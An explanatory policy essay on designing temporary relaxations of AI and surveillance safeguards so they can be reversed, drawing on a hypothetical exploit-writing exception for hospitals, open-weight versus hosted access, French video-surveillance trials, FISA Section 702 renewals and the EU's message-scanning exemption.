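# Designing temporary AI safeguard relaxations to be reversible

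## What it takes for a relaxed safeguard to come back

An AI safeguard is a rule, technical limit or review step that restricts what an AI system may do or who may use it, such as a company's policy against helping customers break into computers or a filter that blocks such requests. A relaxation is a decision to suspend, weaken or postpone a safeguard, or to grant an exception to it. Governments and AI developers relax safeguards for many reasons. In a war, an emergency or a race with a rival, one reason is that they believe they cannot currently accept the delay or lost capability that a safeguard causes. Because this reason depends on the circumstances, they often promise that the safeguard will return.

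A relaxation is reversible if people can later restore the safeguard with most of its former effect. A government that reinstates a rule word for word may not achieve this, because what the rule used to prevent may already have happened. Reversibility depends partly on law and politics, and partly on who physically holds a copy of the AI model.

### A limit on cyber-security help, loosened three ways

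Cyber-security shows the problem well because a model that finds a hole in a hospital's network helps both those who would patch it and those who would break in through it. In August 2026 more than 100 signatories warned in an open letter that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon face AI-enabled attacks, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Two months later OpenAI argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the world is in a "defender's window", a limited period for giving defenders advanced AI before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available.

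In this invented example, a developer sells access to a general-purpose model that refuses to write exploits, which are working code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. A wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, then hits hospitals. Hospital security teams want exploits to check which of their own machines are vulnerable, and the developer agrees to relax the restriction for 90 days.

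An AI company could relax its limit on exploit-writing by changing the rule. It would rewrite its usage policy to allow exploit-writing for any customer who states a defensive purpose, and adjust the model to match. It could instead widen access by keeping the limit for the general public and approving another 400 security teams to use a version without it. Or it could publish a copy of the model without the limit, which anyone could download.

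The three look much alike to a hospital on the first day, since a staff member who asks for an exploit gets one, but they start to differ on day 91.

### Weights, APIs and who holds the copy

A stored AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned, which is why other people can reuse and adapt a model once they have its weights. Anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run the model without permission. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

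The alternative is hosted access. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for one program to send requests to another. The hospital's software sends a question, and the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* uses the term structured access for such arrangements when they come with rules on use. Its example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI barred certain applications, such as targeted political advertising, and could enforce the ban by monitoring customers and cutting off those who broke it. If the model turned out to do serious harm, OpenAI could narrow its scope or withdraw it.

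*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit request rates, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

Developers can train a model to refuse, which builds the safeguard into the weights, or they can put a filter around the model on the server. Anthropic used a filter in June 2026. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received with some safeguards lifted. The public version ran behind classifiers, separate programs that diverted requests touching cyber-security, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. A filter protects only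 the provider's own service, because anyone running a downloaded copy can leave it out. A trained refusal comes with the copy, but the holder can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples.

### Day 91

If the hypothetical developer changed the rule, someone inside the company has to change it back, and engineers have to restore whatever enforced it. That may take only one line in the model's instructions. But if the developer loosened the limit by retraining the model to refuse less often, restoring the old policy wording has no effect until the developer retrains the model again or returns to an earlier version. Similarly, a company that suspends human review of exploit requests and moves the reviewers to other work can reinstate the requirement in a minute, but may then need months to rebuild the team.

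A developer that approved 400 extra teams needs an accurate list of them. An administrator can then withdraw their special access in an afternoon and return them to the public version without their cooperation. The exception is a team that runs the model on its own computers, as hospitals and defence ministries sometimes have reason to do. Under this arrangement, called customer-controlled deployment, the developer can neither monitor the model nor stop it. The developer knows who has the copy, which it would not know if it had published the model, but it depends on the customer to switch it off.

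If the developer published the weights, it can delete its download page and ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to remove their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers such removals a significant barrier to casual misuse, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a new version with the limit restored, but holders of the old one don't have to adopt it, and attackers have good reason not to.

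Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. They wrote the framework jointly for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has itself released open models, so the point is unlikely to be just a closed developer's complaint about its competitors. Although release is still irreversible, they add that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced attackers.

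The irreversibility that worries regulators is the reason some users want open weights. A hospital that holds its own copy of a model does not depend on a company's continued goodwill, and nobody can cut it off in the middle of an attack. Tse and colleagues count reduced dependence on a few closed providers among the benefits of open weights for defenders. Part of the disagreement about releasing models is therefore about who should be able to withdraw access.

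### Five questions

Whether the device is an expiry date, a waiver (an official's permission to skip a safeguard in a particular case), a licence or a contract, the same five questions bring out how far a relaxation is reversible:

1. Who must act for the safeguard to return?
2. Can anyone technically restore it?
3. Who bears the cost of restoring it?
4. Who can override the restoration?
5. What remains in the world afterwards, in copies, data, skills and habits?

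Who must act depends on the default, meaning what happens to the relaxation if nobody does anything. If the 400 security teams received passwords that stop working after 90 days, the safeguard would return by itself, and anyone who wanted an extension would have to ask for it. If the developer instead promised to "review the arrangement after 90 days", the relaxation would continue until the people who wanted the safeguard back got it restored. A press release could describe either arrangement as temporary. A sunset clause, which ends a legal measure on a set date unless someone extends it, works like the expiring password.

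Even when a safeguard can technically be restored, that may matter little if the people who would lose out have a strong case against it. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak that gives approved defenders access to its cyber-security tools. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the company reports that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is using Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure amid persistent attacks, and that NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the short chunks of text that a model processes) with OpenAI's models. The figures are OpenAI's own, but they give an idea of what withdrawing access would involve. Users would feel the loss at once, and the provider would lose their business. The people protected by the restored limit would not know they had avoided an attack, so they would not press the company to restore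 it.

A chief executive can override the security team's decision to restore a safeguard, a minister can pressure the chief executive, and a legislature can extend its own sunset clause the week before it takes effect. When a model's weights are published, anyone with a copy can override the developer by removing a limit it has restored.

The question of what remains after a safeguard is restored is the easiest to forget, because restoring a setting feels like undoing what was done under it. In the invented case, the exploits that hospital staff generated in 90 days still exist on 400 networks, and staff have learned how to ask for them. Other developers may have loosened their own limits to keep up. Real programmes have similar lasting effects. OpenAI supported the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, in which participants built and deployed AI agents for cyber operations, and they keep their new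 skills whatever happens to their access. Some lasting effects are useful. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers, and MikroTik has released fixes that will remain after any change of policy.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) examines a small version of this problem in AI agents that can rewrite their own instructions. Restoring the old instruction file may leave in place the memories that the agent formed under the altered one, so the file looks correct but the old behaviour has not fully returned. The paper recommends timing reviews by the deepest layer that is changing, not the layer that is easiest to read. Its setting is narrow, but the advice also applies to safeguard relaxations. If exploits spread between hospitals within a week, a review on day 90 comes about twelve weeks late.

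### When the crisis has not ended

Almost any device will restore a safeguard if the crisis ends on schedule and nobody still wants the exception. The harder test is renewed crisis pressure, meaning a new or continuing emergency that gives people a reason to keep the safeguard off when it is due back. In the example, a second wave of ransomware arrives on day 85, or the first wave never stops. There is no reason to think either case unusual, since the developer picked 90 days in the middle of an emergency, when nobody knew how long the attacks would last. The reasoning behind a defender's window has a further problem, because the window closes when attackers widely have advanced tools of their own, and defenders will hardly need the help any less then.

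In American emergency law, a check on temporary powers can fail because Congress doesn't carry it out or because the president vetoes the result. Emergency powers give a president extra legal leeway until the crisis passes or Congress has time to act, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* describes what often follows as a ratchet effect, in which "temporary" measures expand government permanently. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending any emergency still in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a Senate committee did this for two consecutive periods over the Iran emergency, which President Carter declared in 1979. The report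 identifies no public record of another such meeting until a House member introduced a resolution in 2005. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists the Iran emergency as still in force, last renewed in November 2025. In 2019, both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the 248 House votes to override him fell short of two-thirds.

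For most of the 25 years after 1980, the review failed because nobody used it. In 2019 members used the act's power to try to end an emergency, but the president blocked them. When a committee meets, examines an emergency and decides to keep it, as the Senate committee did in 1980, the review has worked even though the emergency continues.

The two failures need different repairs. In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson attributes the long life of emergency regimes mainly to constitutional design and less to a lack of political will. The 2019 votes fit that view well, because majorities in both chambers had the will but the design required two-thirds. The long silence before 2005 fits it less well, because the act already called for a meeting every six months and Congress came to treat the meeting as optional. A different default might have helped there, as might an outsider keeping track of the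 meetings. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely* names independent watchdogs and sunset provisions as the two factors that research suggests counter the ratchet.

In the invented case, the device goes unused if nobody holds the 90-day review because the manager who scheduled it has changed jobs, and the limit stays off. Expiring passwords would solve that. The device is defeated if the security team restores the limit on day 91, hospitals complain to the health minister, the minister calls the chief executive, and the limit is off again by day 93. Expiring passwords would not have helped then, because someone with the authority to issue new ones wanted them issued. The developer would have needed some way to make that decision slower or harder, or another way to protect the hospitals. In both cases, an outsider who checks on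 day 120 finds the limit off and cannot tell which repair is needed without a record of whether anyone tried to restore it.

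## Expiry dates and repeated extensions

A sunset clause ends a relaxation automatically if everyone forgets to review it. Legislatures have put such clauses on police and intelligence powers for decades, and there is a fair record of what happens when supporters remember the date. They usually get an extension, and often several. The clause may still have helped by then, by leading to new evidence or a concession. How much it helps depends on parts of the clause that get less attention than the date.

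### The parts of a sunset clause

A complete expiry clause sets an end date, an evaluation due before that date, a vote on renewal, and a wind-down of the equipment and data that the relaxation left behind. These parts can vary widely, as in France's RIPOST law of August 2026, a broad act on public order and policing that created or prolonged several surveillance trials at once.

An expiry date makes supporters of a measure ask again if they want to keep it. In the text that the French Sénat published after Parliament's final vote in July 2026, the trial of algorithmic video surveillance ends on 31 December 2030. A trial of front-facing cameras on trains lasts three years from the day a government decree takes effect, so ministers influence the end date by choosing when to issue the decree. The law also lets police intelligence staff run software over number-plate records to look for suspicious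 journeys. That trial also lasts three years from a decree, but the law keeps the decree unpublished, so outsiders may not know when the trial ends.

The evaluation is meant to give legislators evidence while they can still act on it. The government must report to Parliament on the train cameras within two years, which leaves about a year to debate the report. The number-plate report is due during the last six months, so it could arrive a week before the end and still be on time. Its contents are better specified, though, so the ministry that wants the power has less room to choose what to count. The report must give the amount of data collected, the number of journeys the software flagged and the number of investigations that followed, and the justice ministry must write a part on whether any of this helped prosecutors.

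A renewal vote makes legislators take a public position on a measure they may have passed in a hurry. It also gives sceptics bargaining power, because supporters need votes before a deadline and may accept new conditions to get them. Both effects weaken if leaders include the renewal in a larger bill that few members are willing to vote down.

When the legal authority expires, everything needed to revive it stays in place unless somebody winds the system down by switching off the software, deleting the data and ending the contracts. During the French trials, operators may keep train recordings for up to 30 days and data for the number-plate analysis for up to four months. The articles that create these trials don't require anyone to remove the cameras or software at the end, although a decree could add that requirement.

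### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that analyses camera feeds and alerts an operator when it detects one of a fixed list of situations. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of the software on footage from drones and existing security cameras, at sports, recreational and cultural events exposed to terrorism or serious violence. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld the article. A decree of August 2023 listed eight situations to detect, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, sudden crowd movements and people entering closed areas. The software may not use facial recognition. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025, about six months after the Paralympics closed.

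An official committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, evaluated the trial and reported in January 2025. It found that technical performance was uneven and varied with the operator, the type of event and the position of the cameras. The software was better at detecting people entering closed areas than events that are harder to define, such as a dangerous crowd movement. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, recalls that the committee criticised both the effectiveness and the usefulness of the technology. *Sous-amendement n° 1091* (Vicot, Allemand et al., 2026), a proposal from Socialist deputies, says the software mistook car headlights for fires and homeless people for abandoned objects. The deputies wanted the trial to end, and their examples do not give an error rate.

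In spring 2025 Parliament added an extension of the trial to a bill on public transport security. On 24 April, in decision 2025-878 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension as a legislative rider (*cavalier législatif*), because it had no link to the bill as first introduced. The Conseil did not rule on whether the surveillance was justified. The trial had already expired on 31 March, so the ruling left it without a legal basis, and the restriction on automated analysis of public cameras applied again for almost a year.

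The lapse restored the safeguard, though the evaluation had little to do with it. A majority in Parliament had voted to continue the trial, but a rule about how to amend bills blocked the extension. The government also lost little that it would need later. The software analyses images from cameras that the police and transport operators already run, so reviving the trial required a new authorisation and contracts with suppliers, but not a new network of cameras.

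Parliament granted the authorisation in the law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which set a new end date of 31 December 2027, according to a deputies' amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. One argument for it was that planners had run short of time before the 2024 Games. A deputy made this point in a committee debate there and named the video software as one of two areas where it showed. The threat was also real, since saboteurs attacked several high-speed rail lines on the night before the 2024 opening ceremony, according to an Assemblée nationale paper on the Winter Games bill. Still, the new end date fell more than two years before the Games it was supposed to serve.

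The government did not wait for it. By June 2026 deputies were examining the RIPOST bill, whose article 19 (article 50 of the published law) moved the end of the video trial from 2027 to 31 December 2030. The law committee deleted the article by adopting *Amendement n° CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026). In July the government restored it by amendment, and the Assemblée rejected a Socialist attempt to keep the 2027 date. On 14 August the Conseil constitutionnel struck down seven provisions of the law, but La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* does not list the video trial among them. The law appeared in the official journal the following Wednesday, according to Boursorama's *Loi Ripost* (2026).

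The extension also allows the software to run, as well as at events, in and around buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list of these places. Transport minister Philippe Tabarot named the Gare du Nord in Paris, airports and Marseille's Saint-Charles station as candidates, according to Başhoruz (2026).

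The permits for each use within the trial have their own expiry dates, and the new law loosened some of these as well. A permit for an event still lasts one month and is renewable. In exceptional circumstances it can last up to three months, also renewable, which La Quadrature du Net expects to become almost permanent in practice. A permit for a permanently exposed place lasts as long as the authorisation for its cameras, which can be up to five years under French law. When the new law took effect, the trial had less than four and a half years left, until the end of 2030, so one permit for a large station could cover the rest of it. The authorities must suspend a permit once the conditions for it no longer hold, but it is hard to see when that would happen at a place classed as permanently at risk.

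In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), the government argued for the extension on the grounds that the permitted purposes had not changed, and that more could be learned before the final evaluation if use were more varied and frequent. It wanted to include political events, such as an international summit, and exposed sites, such as a tourist attraction. It also pointed out that the widening came from a Senate review by Françoise Dumont and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie. Socialist deputies opposed the extension even though La Gontrie is a senator from their own party.

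Opponents' main objection was that the trial had already been evaluated without convincing results. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues wrote in a sub-amendment from the Green group that no evaluation had convincingly shown the software to be effective. Molac (2026), in *Amendement n° CL268*, called the evaluation of the Olympic phase very mixed and added that Parliament had only just renewed the trial. Vicot and colleagues cited the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, which warns that such tools change the nature of video surveillance and could lead to generalised analysis of people in public.

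They also quoted a parliamentary finding that the software helps less where many officers are present. They took this as a sign that the government wanted to replace police with machines, but the finding is also the government's best argument for more testing. An Olympic venue full of police may be the worst place to learn whether the software is useful, and an ordinary station on a weekday would be a fairer test. That would justify moving the trial to a few stations for a limited time and publishing the results before another vote. It does not explain why the trial must run until the end of 2030, or why permits at the new sites should last so long.

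RIPOST also moved the trial's next evaluation from 2027 to 2030, so Parliament extended the trial before that evaluation was due and postponed it in the same article. Article 10 sets no result, such as a maximum rate of false alarms, at which the trial would have to stop. Supporters can therefore use a mixed report to argue for more testing, and opponents can use it to argue for ending the trial.

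The expiry date did some good. It forced the government to return to Parliament three times between 2025 and 2026, and critics had an official evaluation to quote each time. But a trial that was meant to last 22 months is now due to end more than seven and a half years after the law that created it. La Quadrature du Net describes this as a strategy of small steps that makes the technology part of daily life before there is a full debate. That is a fair description of the effect, whether or not the government intended it.

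### Duties postponed before they began

Legislators can also relax a safeguard that has not yet started by postponing its start date. The duties then begin automatically on the new date unless legislators act again. This default is strong on paper but weaker in practice, because the people who would have to comply have just learned that asking for a postponement works, and they have every reason to ask for another.

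The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or judges whether someone should get a loan, to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied, so no provider has ever had to comply with them.

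The European Commission argued for delay because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Its original proposal, in November 2025, was for the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. The legislators kept only the fixed dates. That was probably the better choice, because a start that depended on readiness would reward anyone who could hold up the standards or other support. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the same argument will support a second delay.

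Postponing a safeguard can also reduce the number of systems it covers once it takes effect. Under article 111 of the AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by a later deadline. The Commission proposed moving the cut-off for existing systems together with the start date. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 would then be exempt from duties it would have faced under the original 2026 start date, for as long as its design did not change significantly.

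Colorado also delayed its AI rules, on a smaller scale. In May 2024 it enacted a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment caused by an automated decision. The duties were to start on 1 February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a substantial rewrite and instead passed a bill that moved the start to 30 June 2026. This delay mainly gave them time to renegotiate the duties, whereas the European delay was at least meant to allow time to prepare.

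A duty that has never applied is harder to defend than one that has lapsed. When the French trial ended in 2025, the police returned to the way they had worked two years earlier. Colorado and the EU have no earlier period of compliance to return to, with trained staff and a record of harms avoided. Companies that prepared early have lost money by doing so, and next time they may wait to see whether the deadline is kept.

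### Two American surveillance laws

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. A temporary measure can therefore become permanent, as well as expire or be extended, and an expiry date cannot prevent this.

Three powers kept their expiry dates: obtaining business records, following a target who keeps changing phones, and monitoring a "lone wolf" suspect with no known tie to a foreign group. The last of these came from a 2004 law. Congress extended the powers six more times by the end of 2019, but they lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal four days earlier. The Senate passed an amended version in May, President Trump threatened a veto, and the chambers never agreed on one text. The COVID-19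 emergency had nothing to do with terrorism, and it took up time that Congress needed to settle the dispute. The lapse was only partial, because investigators could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has a longer history of renewals. Since 2008 it has let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collection for those Americans. Some members of both parties have wanted a court to approve such searches for almost two decades, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Each expiry date has given them a chance to push for that requirement.

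| Deadline | What Congress did | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Renewed it for five years | 31 December 2017 |
| 31 December 2017 | Short extension in a spending bill | 19 January 2018 |
| 19 January 2018 | Renewed it for almost six years | 31 December 2023 |
| 31 December 2023 | Short extension in the annual defence bill | 19 April 2024 |
| 19 April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, with new rules on searches | 20 April 2026 |
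| 20 April 2026 | Ten-day extension | 30 April 2026 |
| 30 April 2026 | Extension of about six weeks | 12 June 2026 |
| 12 June 2026 | House rejected another short extension | None: it lapsed |

Congress extended Section 702 at seven of its eight deadlines. It extended the three PATRIOT-era powers at nine of ten, counting the two short extensions and the renewal of 2005 and 2006. These rates don't represent temporary laws in general, because both laws are well known for the fights over them, and a minor measure that nobody cared enough to extend would leave much less of a record. But they are the cases closest to a wartime relaxation, where officials warn that people will die if the power ends.

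The deadlines did lead to some new safeguards. The 2024 renewal required sign-off, written justifications and records for FBI searches of Americans' communications. In April 2026 House leaders failed to pass a five-year extension and then an 18-month one, because some members of their own party held out for more protection. *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that they got a ten-day stopgap instead. A longer stopgap followed. The House also voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until April 2029, with monthly reviews of FBI searches and criminal penalties for misuse, but attached it to an unrelated ban on a central-bank digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

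On 11 June the House rejected a further short extension by 198 votes to 218, as members were leaving for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026) reported opposition from both parties. Privacy was only one reason for it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* attributes the Democrats' refusal to the appointment of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. The authority expired the next day. As in France the year before, a safeguard returned mostly for reasons that had little to do with its merits.

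The expiry of Section 702, a US surveillance power, has so far changed little in practice. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted disagreement at the time over what a lapse would mean. On 17 March, before any of the 2026 deadlines, the court that oversees the programme had authorised another year of collection, and that order remained valid after the law expired. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a quick renewal because internet companies might start refusing to cooperate. A long wind-down like this avoids a sudden loss of intelligence, which makes it easier for legislators to let a deadline pass. It also means that legislators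 learn little from a lapse about whether the country can manage without the power.

The evaluation step has gone badly too. The March court order also objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the checks required since 2024, according to reporting summarised by IBTimes UK. The law gave the government until 13 September to declassify the opinion or publish a summary. By 27 October it had done neither, and two Democratic senators accused it of hiding the ruling while it sought renewal. Some members of Congress had been warned of the ruling's contents, but the public and most outside experts would have to judge the renewal without it.

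Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, said in November that Congress could renew Section 702 that year only as part of a larger bill. Banner and Backbone reports pressure to use the annual defence bill, as Congress did in 2023. Reform groups object that members would then have to choose between funding the military's plans and requiring warrants, without a separate vote on warrants. In France, the Conseil constitutionnel struck down an extension because it was attached to an unrelated bill, and the trial it would have extended lapsed for a year. The US Constitution has no such rule for Congress, so congressional leaders decide whether the renewal gets its own vote. The court order that keeps the collection going expires on 17 March 2027.

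## Who has to act when a relaxation runs out

On 26 March 2026, 311 members of the European Parliament voted against extending a temporary exemption from EU privacy law, and it lapsed a week later. On 9 July, 314 members voted to stop it from coming back, but it came back anyway. In March, supporters needed a majority to keep the exemption, whereas in July, opponents needed a majority of the whole Parliament to block it. An end date sets when a decision is due, but the default and the voting threshold determine which side has to win the vote, and that can matter more than the date.

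### An exemption for scanning private messages

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications. Since 21 December 2020 it has covered messaging apps, internet calls and web-based email as well as traditional phone services. Some providers had been scanning their customers' messages for child sexual abuse material for years, and the directive now restricted this. In July 2021 the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232, which exempted voluntary scanning from two articles of the directive for three years while legislators worked on a permanent law.

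Providers can scan by hash-matching, in which software turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with a database of fingerprints. This finds only images already identified as abuse. Providers can also use classifiers, AI programs that estimate whether an unknown image shows abuse or whether a conversation looks like grooming, meaning an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Classifiers can lead to victims nobody knew about, but they can also wrongly flag innocent messages.

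Supporters see the scanning as the protection. Eurochild's *Joint Statement on the end of EU legal basis to detect CSA* (2026), on behalf of child-rights groups, calls detection at scale indispensable because the resulting reports lead police to victims. Opponents such as EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, see the exemption as a relaxation that exposes everyone's messages, including those of people not suspected of anything. The exemption is legally a relaxation, since it suspends a limit on what automated systems may do with private messages, but that doesn't settle which interest should weigh more.

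### The March votes

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, first extended the exemption in 2024, to 3 April 2026, Agence Europe reported. The European Commission did not propose a second extension, to 3 April 2028, until 19 December 2025. That left 15 weeks for a process that usually takes at least a year, according to EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026). EDRi presumes that the Commission was late on purpose, to stop legislators from changing the text, but offers no direct evidence of that motive.

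On 11 March the Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and narrower extension that would have ended on 3 August 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), members wanted to restrict scanning to known material and material flagged by users or recognised organisations, and to target people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected. They also wanted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

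Talks with the Council failed five days later. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that the governments could be flexible about the length of the extension but refused to narrow the scanning because most thought that would make it useless. On 26 March the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group, tried to win members over to the governments' version. Members rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Despite a last-ditch attempt by EPP group, European Parliament rejects extension*.

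Both institutions had to agree on one text, so either could end the exemption by refusing to agree. Each preferred letting the exemption lapse to accepting the other's version.

### What providers did in the gap

The exemption was out of force for 118 days, from 4 April to 30 July. On the day it expired, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services, in a joint statement that Microsoft published as *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said that companies could no longer look for abuse material in private communications without a legal basis, according to The Record's *Big tech vows to continue CSAM scanning in Europe*. Netzpolitik's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* explains that the companies relied on other grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their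 own terms of service.

So the default restored the safeguard in law, but some of the largest providers carried on as before. This also makes the gap a poor test of what happens when an exemption lapses. Supporters had warned of a collapse in reports, and there was a precedent. NCMEC, the American centre that collects providers' reports and passes them to police, had seen one in the earlier gap, which ran from December 2020 until the first exemption. Its *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) puts the drop in reports from the EU at about 58%. Facebook switched off scanning of private messages in Europe during that gap, whereas in 2026 its parent company, Meta, promised to continue.

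The German evidence from 2026 is mixed. In May, Holger Münch, the head of the federal criminal police, spoke of a noticeable fall in tips from NCMEC, according to *Niedersachsen wirbt für Alternative zu Chatkontrolle*. Netzpolitik later obtained the force's monthly figures, which showed a slight fall to a level still above 500 tips a day. The police told Netzpolitik that the numbers often fluctuate and that they could not yet establish a link with the lapse. About half of the tips concerned nothing criminal.

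EPP Group's *Immediate restoration of child protection online is essential* (2026) claims that Europe missed as many as 55,000 reports a day. That would be about 20 million a year, roughly as many as NCMEC received worldwide in 2024. The claim is hard to believe because four of the biggest companies were still scanning. The fall Münch described may be real, but it was far smaller.

### How 276 votes beat 314

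The Council revived the exemption through the next stage of the EU's legislative procedure. On 2 July it adopted its own text, which restored the exemption until 3 April 2028, and sent it to the Parliament for a second reading. Under the EU treaty, the text becomes law if the Parliament approves it or does nothing within three months. Rejecting or amending it takes a majority of all sitting members, including those who don't vote.

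EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) says the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola of the EPP, had suggested this route to the governments. The EPP then requested an urgent procedure, which skipped the responsible committee and put the vote in the last session before summer, when many members are away.

EDRi campaigned against the exemption, but its figures for the main vote match the official ones. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports 314 votes to reject the Council's text, 276 against rejecting it and 17 abstentions, with a threshold of 360. The Parliament's legislative record entry, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*, gives the same count.

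The vote drew 607 members, and EDRi counts another 112 who did not vote, which makes 719 sitting members. Rejecting the exemption took a majority of all 719, or 360 votes. The opponents had 52% of the votes cast but only 44% of the membership, so they fell 46 short. An absence helped the exemption exactly as much as a vote for it. If the 112 had voted and split the same way as their colleagues, about 58 of them would have voted to reject, and the total of 372 would have been enough. Nobody knows how they would have voted, but the opponents needed only 46 of them.

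The same 360-vote threshold decided what the exemption covers. According to EDRi, members voted 345 to 237 for an amendment to forbid scanning for unknown abuse images, 346 to 254 for one to forbid scanning for grooming, and 322 to 255 for one to limit scanning to specific suspects. All three fell short of the threshold and failed, the one on grooming by 14 votes. These tallies come from EDRi alone, but the final law does allow the scanning that the amendments would have banned.

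An amendment excluding encrypted messages did reach the threshold. The Parliament then voted again on whether to reject the text, with 276 members for rejection, 286 against and 30 abstaining. Under an ordinary majority rule, the first vote would have rejected the Council's text. Once the text excluded encrypted messages, slightly more voting members preferred to let it through. This complicates the campaigners' story, because the high threshold did not force the final law on an unwilling majority. It did, however, keep in that law two kinds of AI scanning that most voting members wanted to remove.

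There is a case for the higher threshold at second reading, because the Parliament has already had a chance to amend the proposal and a poorly attended vote could otherwise undo a compromise that took years. In July, though, the threshold protected a text on which the governments had declined to compromise in March.

### What the lapse won

The new law, Regulation 2026/1881, has applied since 31 July 2026 and ends on 3 April 2028, the date the Commission originally requested. Like the French video surveillance trial, the exemption lapsed and then returned with a later end date. Its opponents gained an encryption clause, which excludes messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied" (Council of the EU, 2026). Without the words "will be", a provider could scan a message on the sender's phone just before encrypting it.

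The governments had refused any narrowing in March and accepted this one in July. France called the wording very broad but agreed to it so that alerts could resume, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The European Commission would have preferred a more precise clause and accepted this one only for a strictly temporary measure, according to its *Opinion of the Commission* (2026). The Commission also noted that the new law is not retroactive, so the companies that kept scanning during the gap cannot rely on it for those months.

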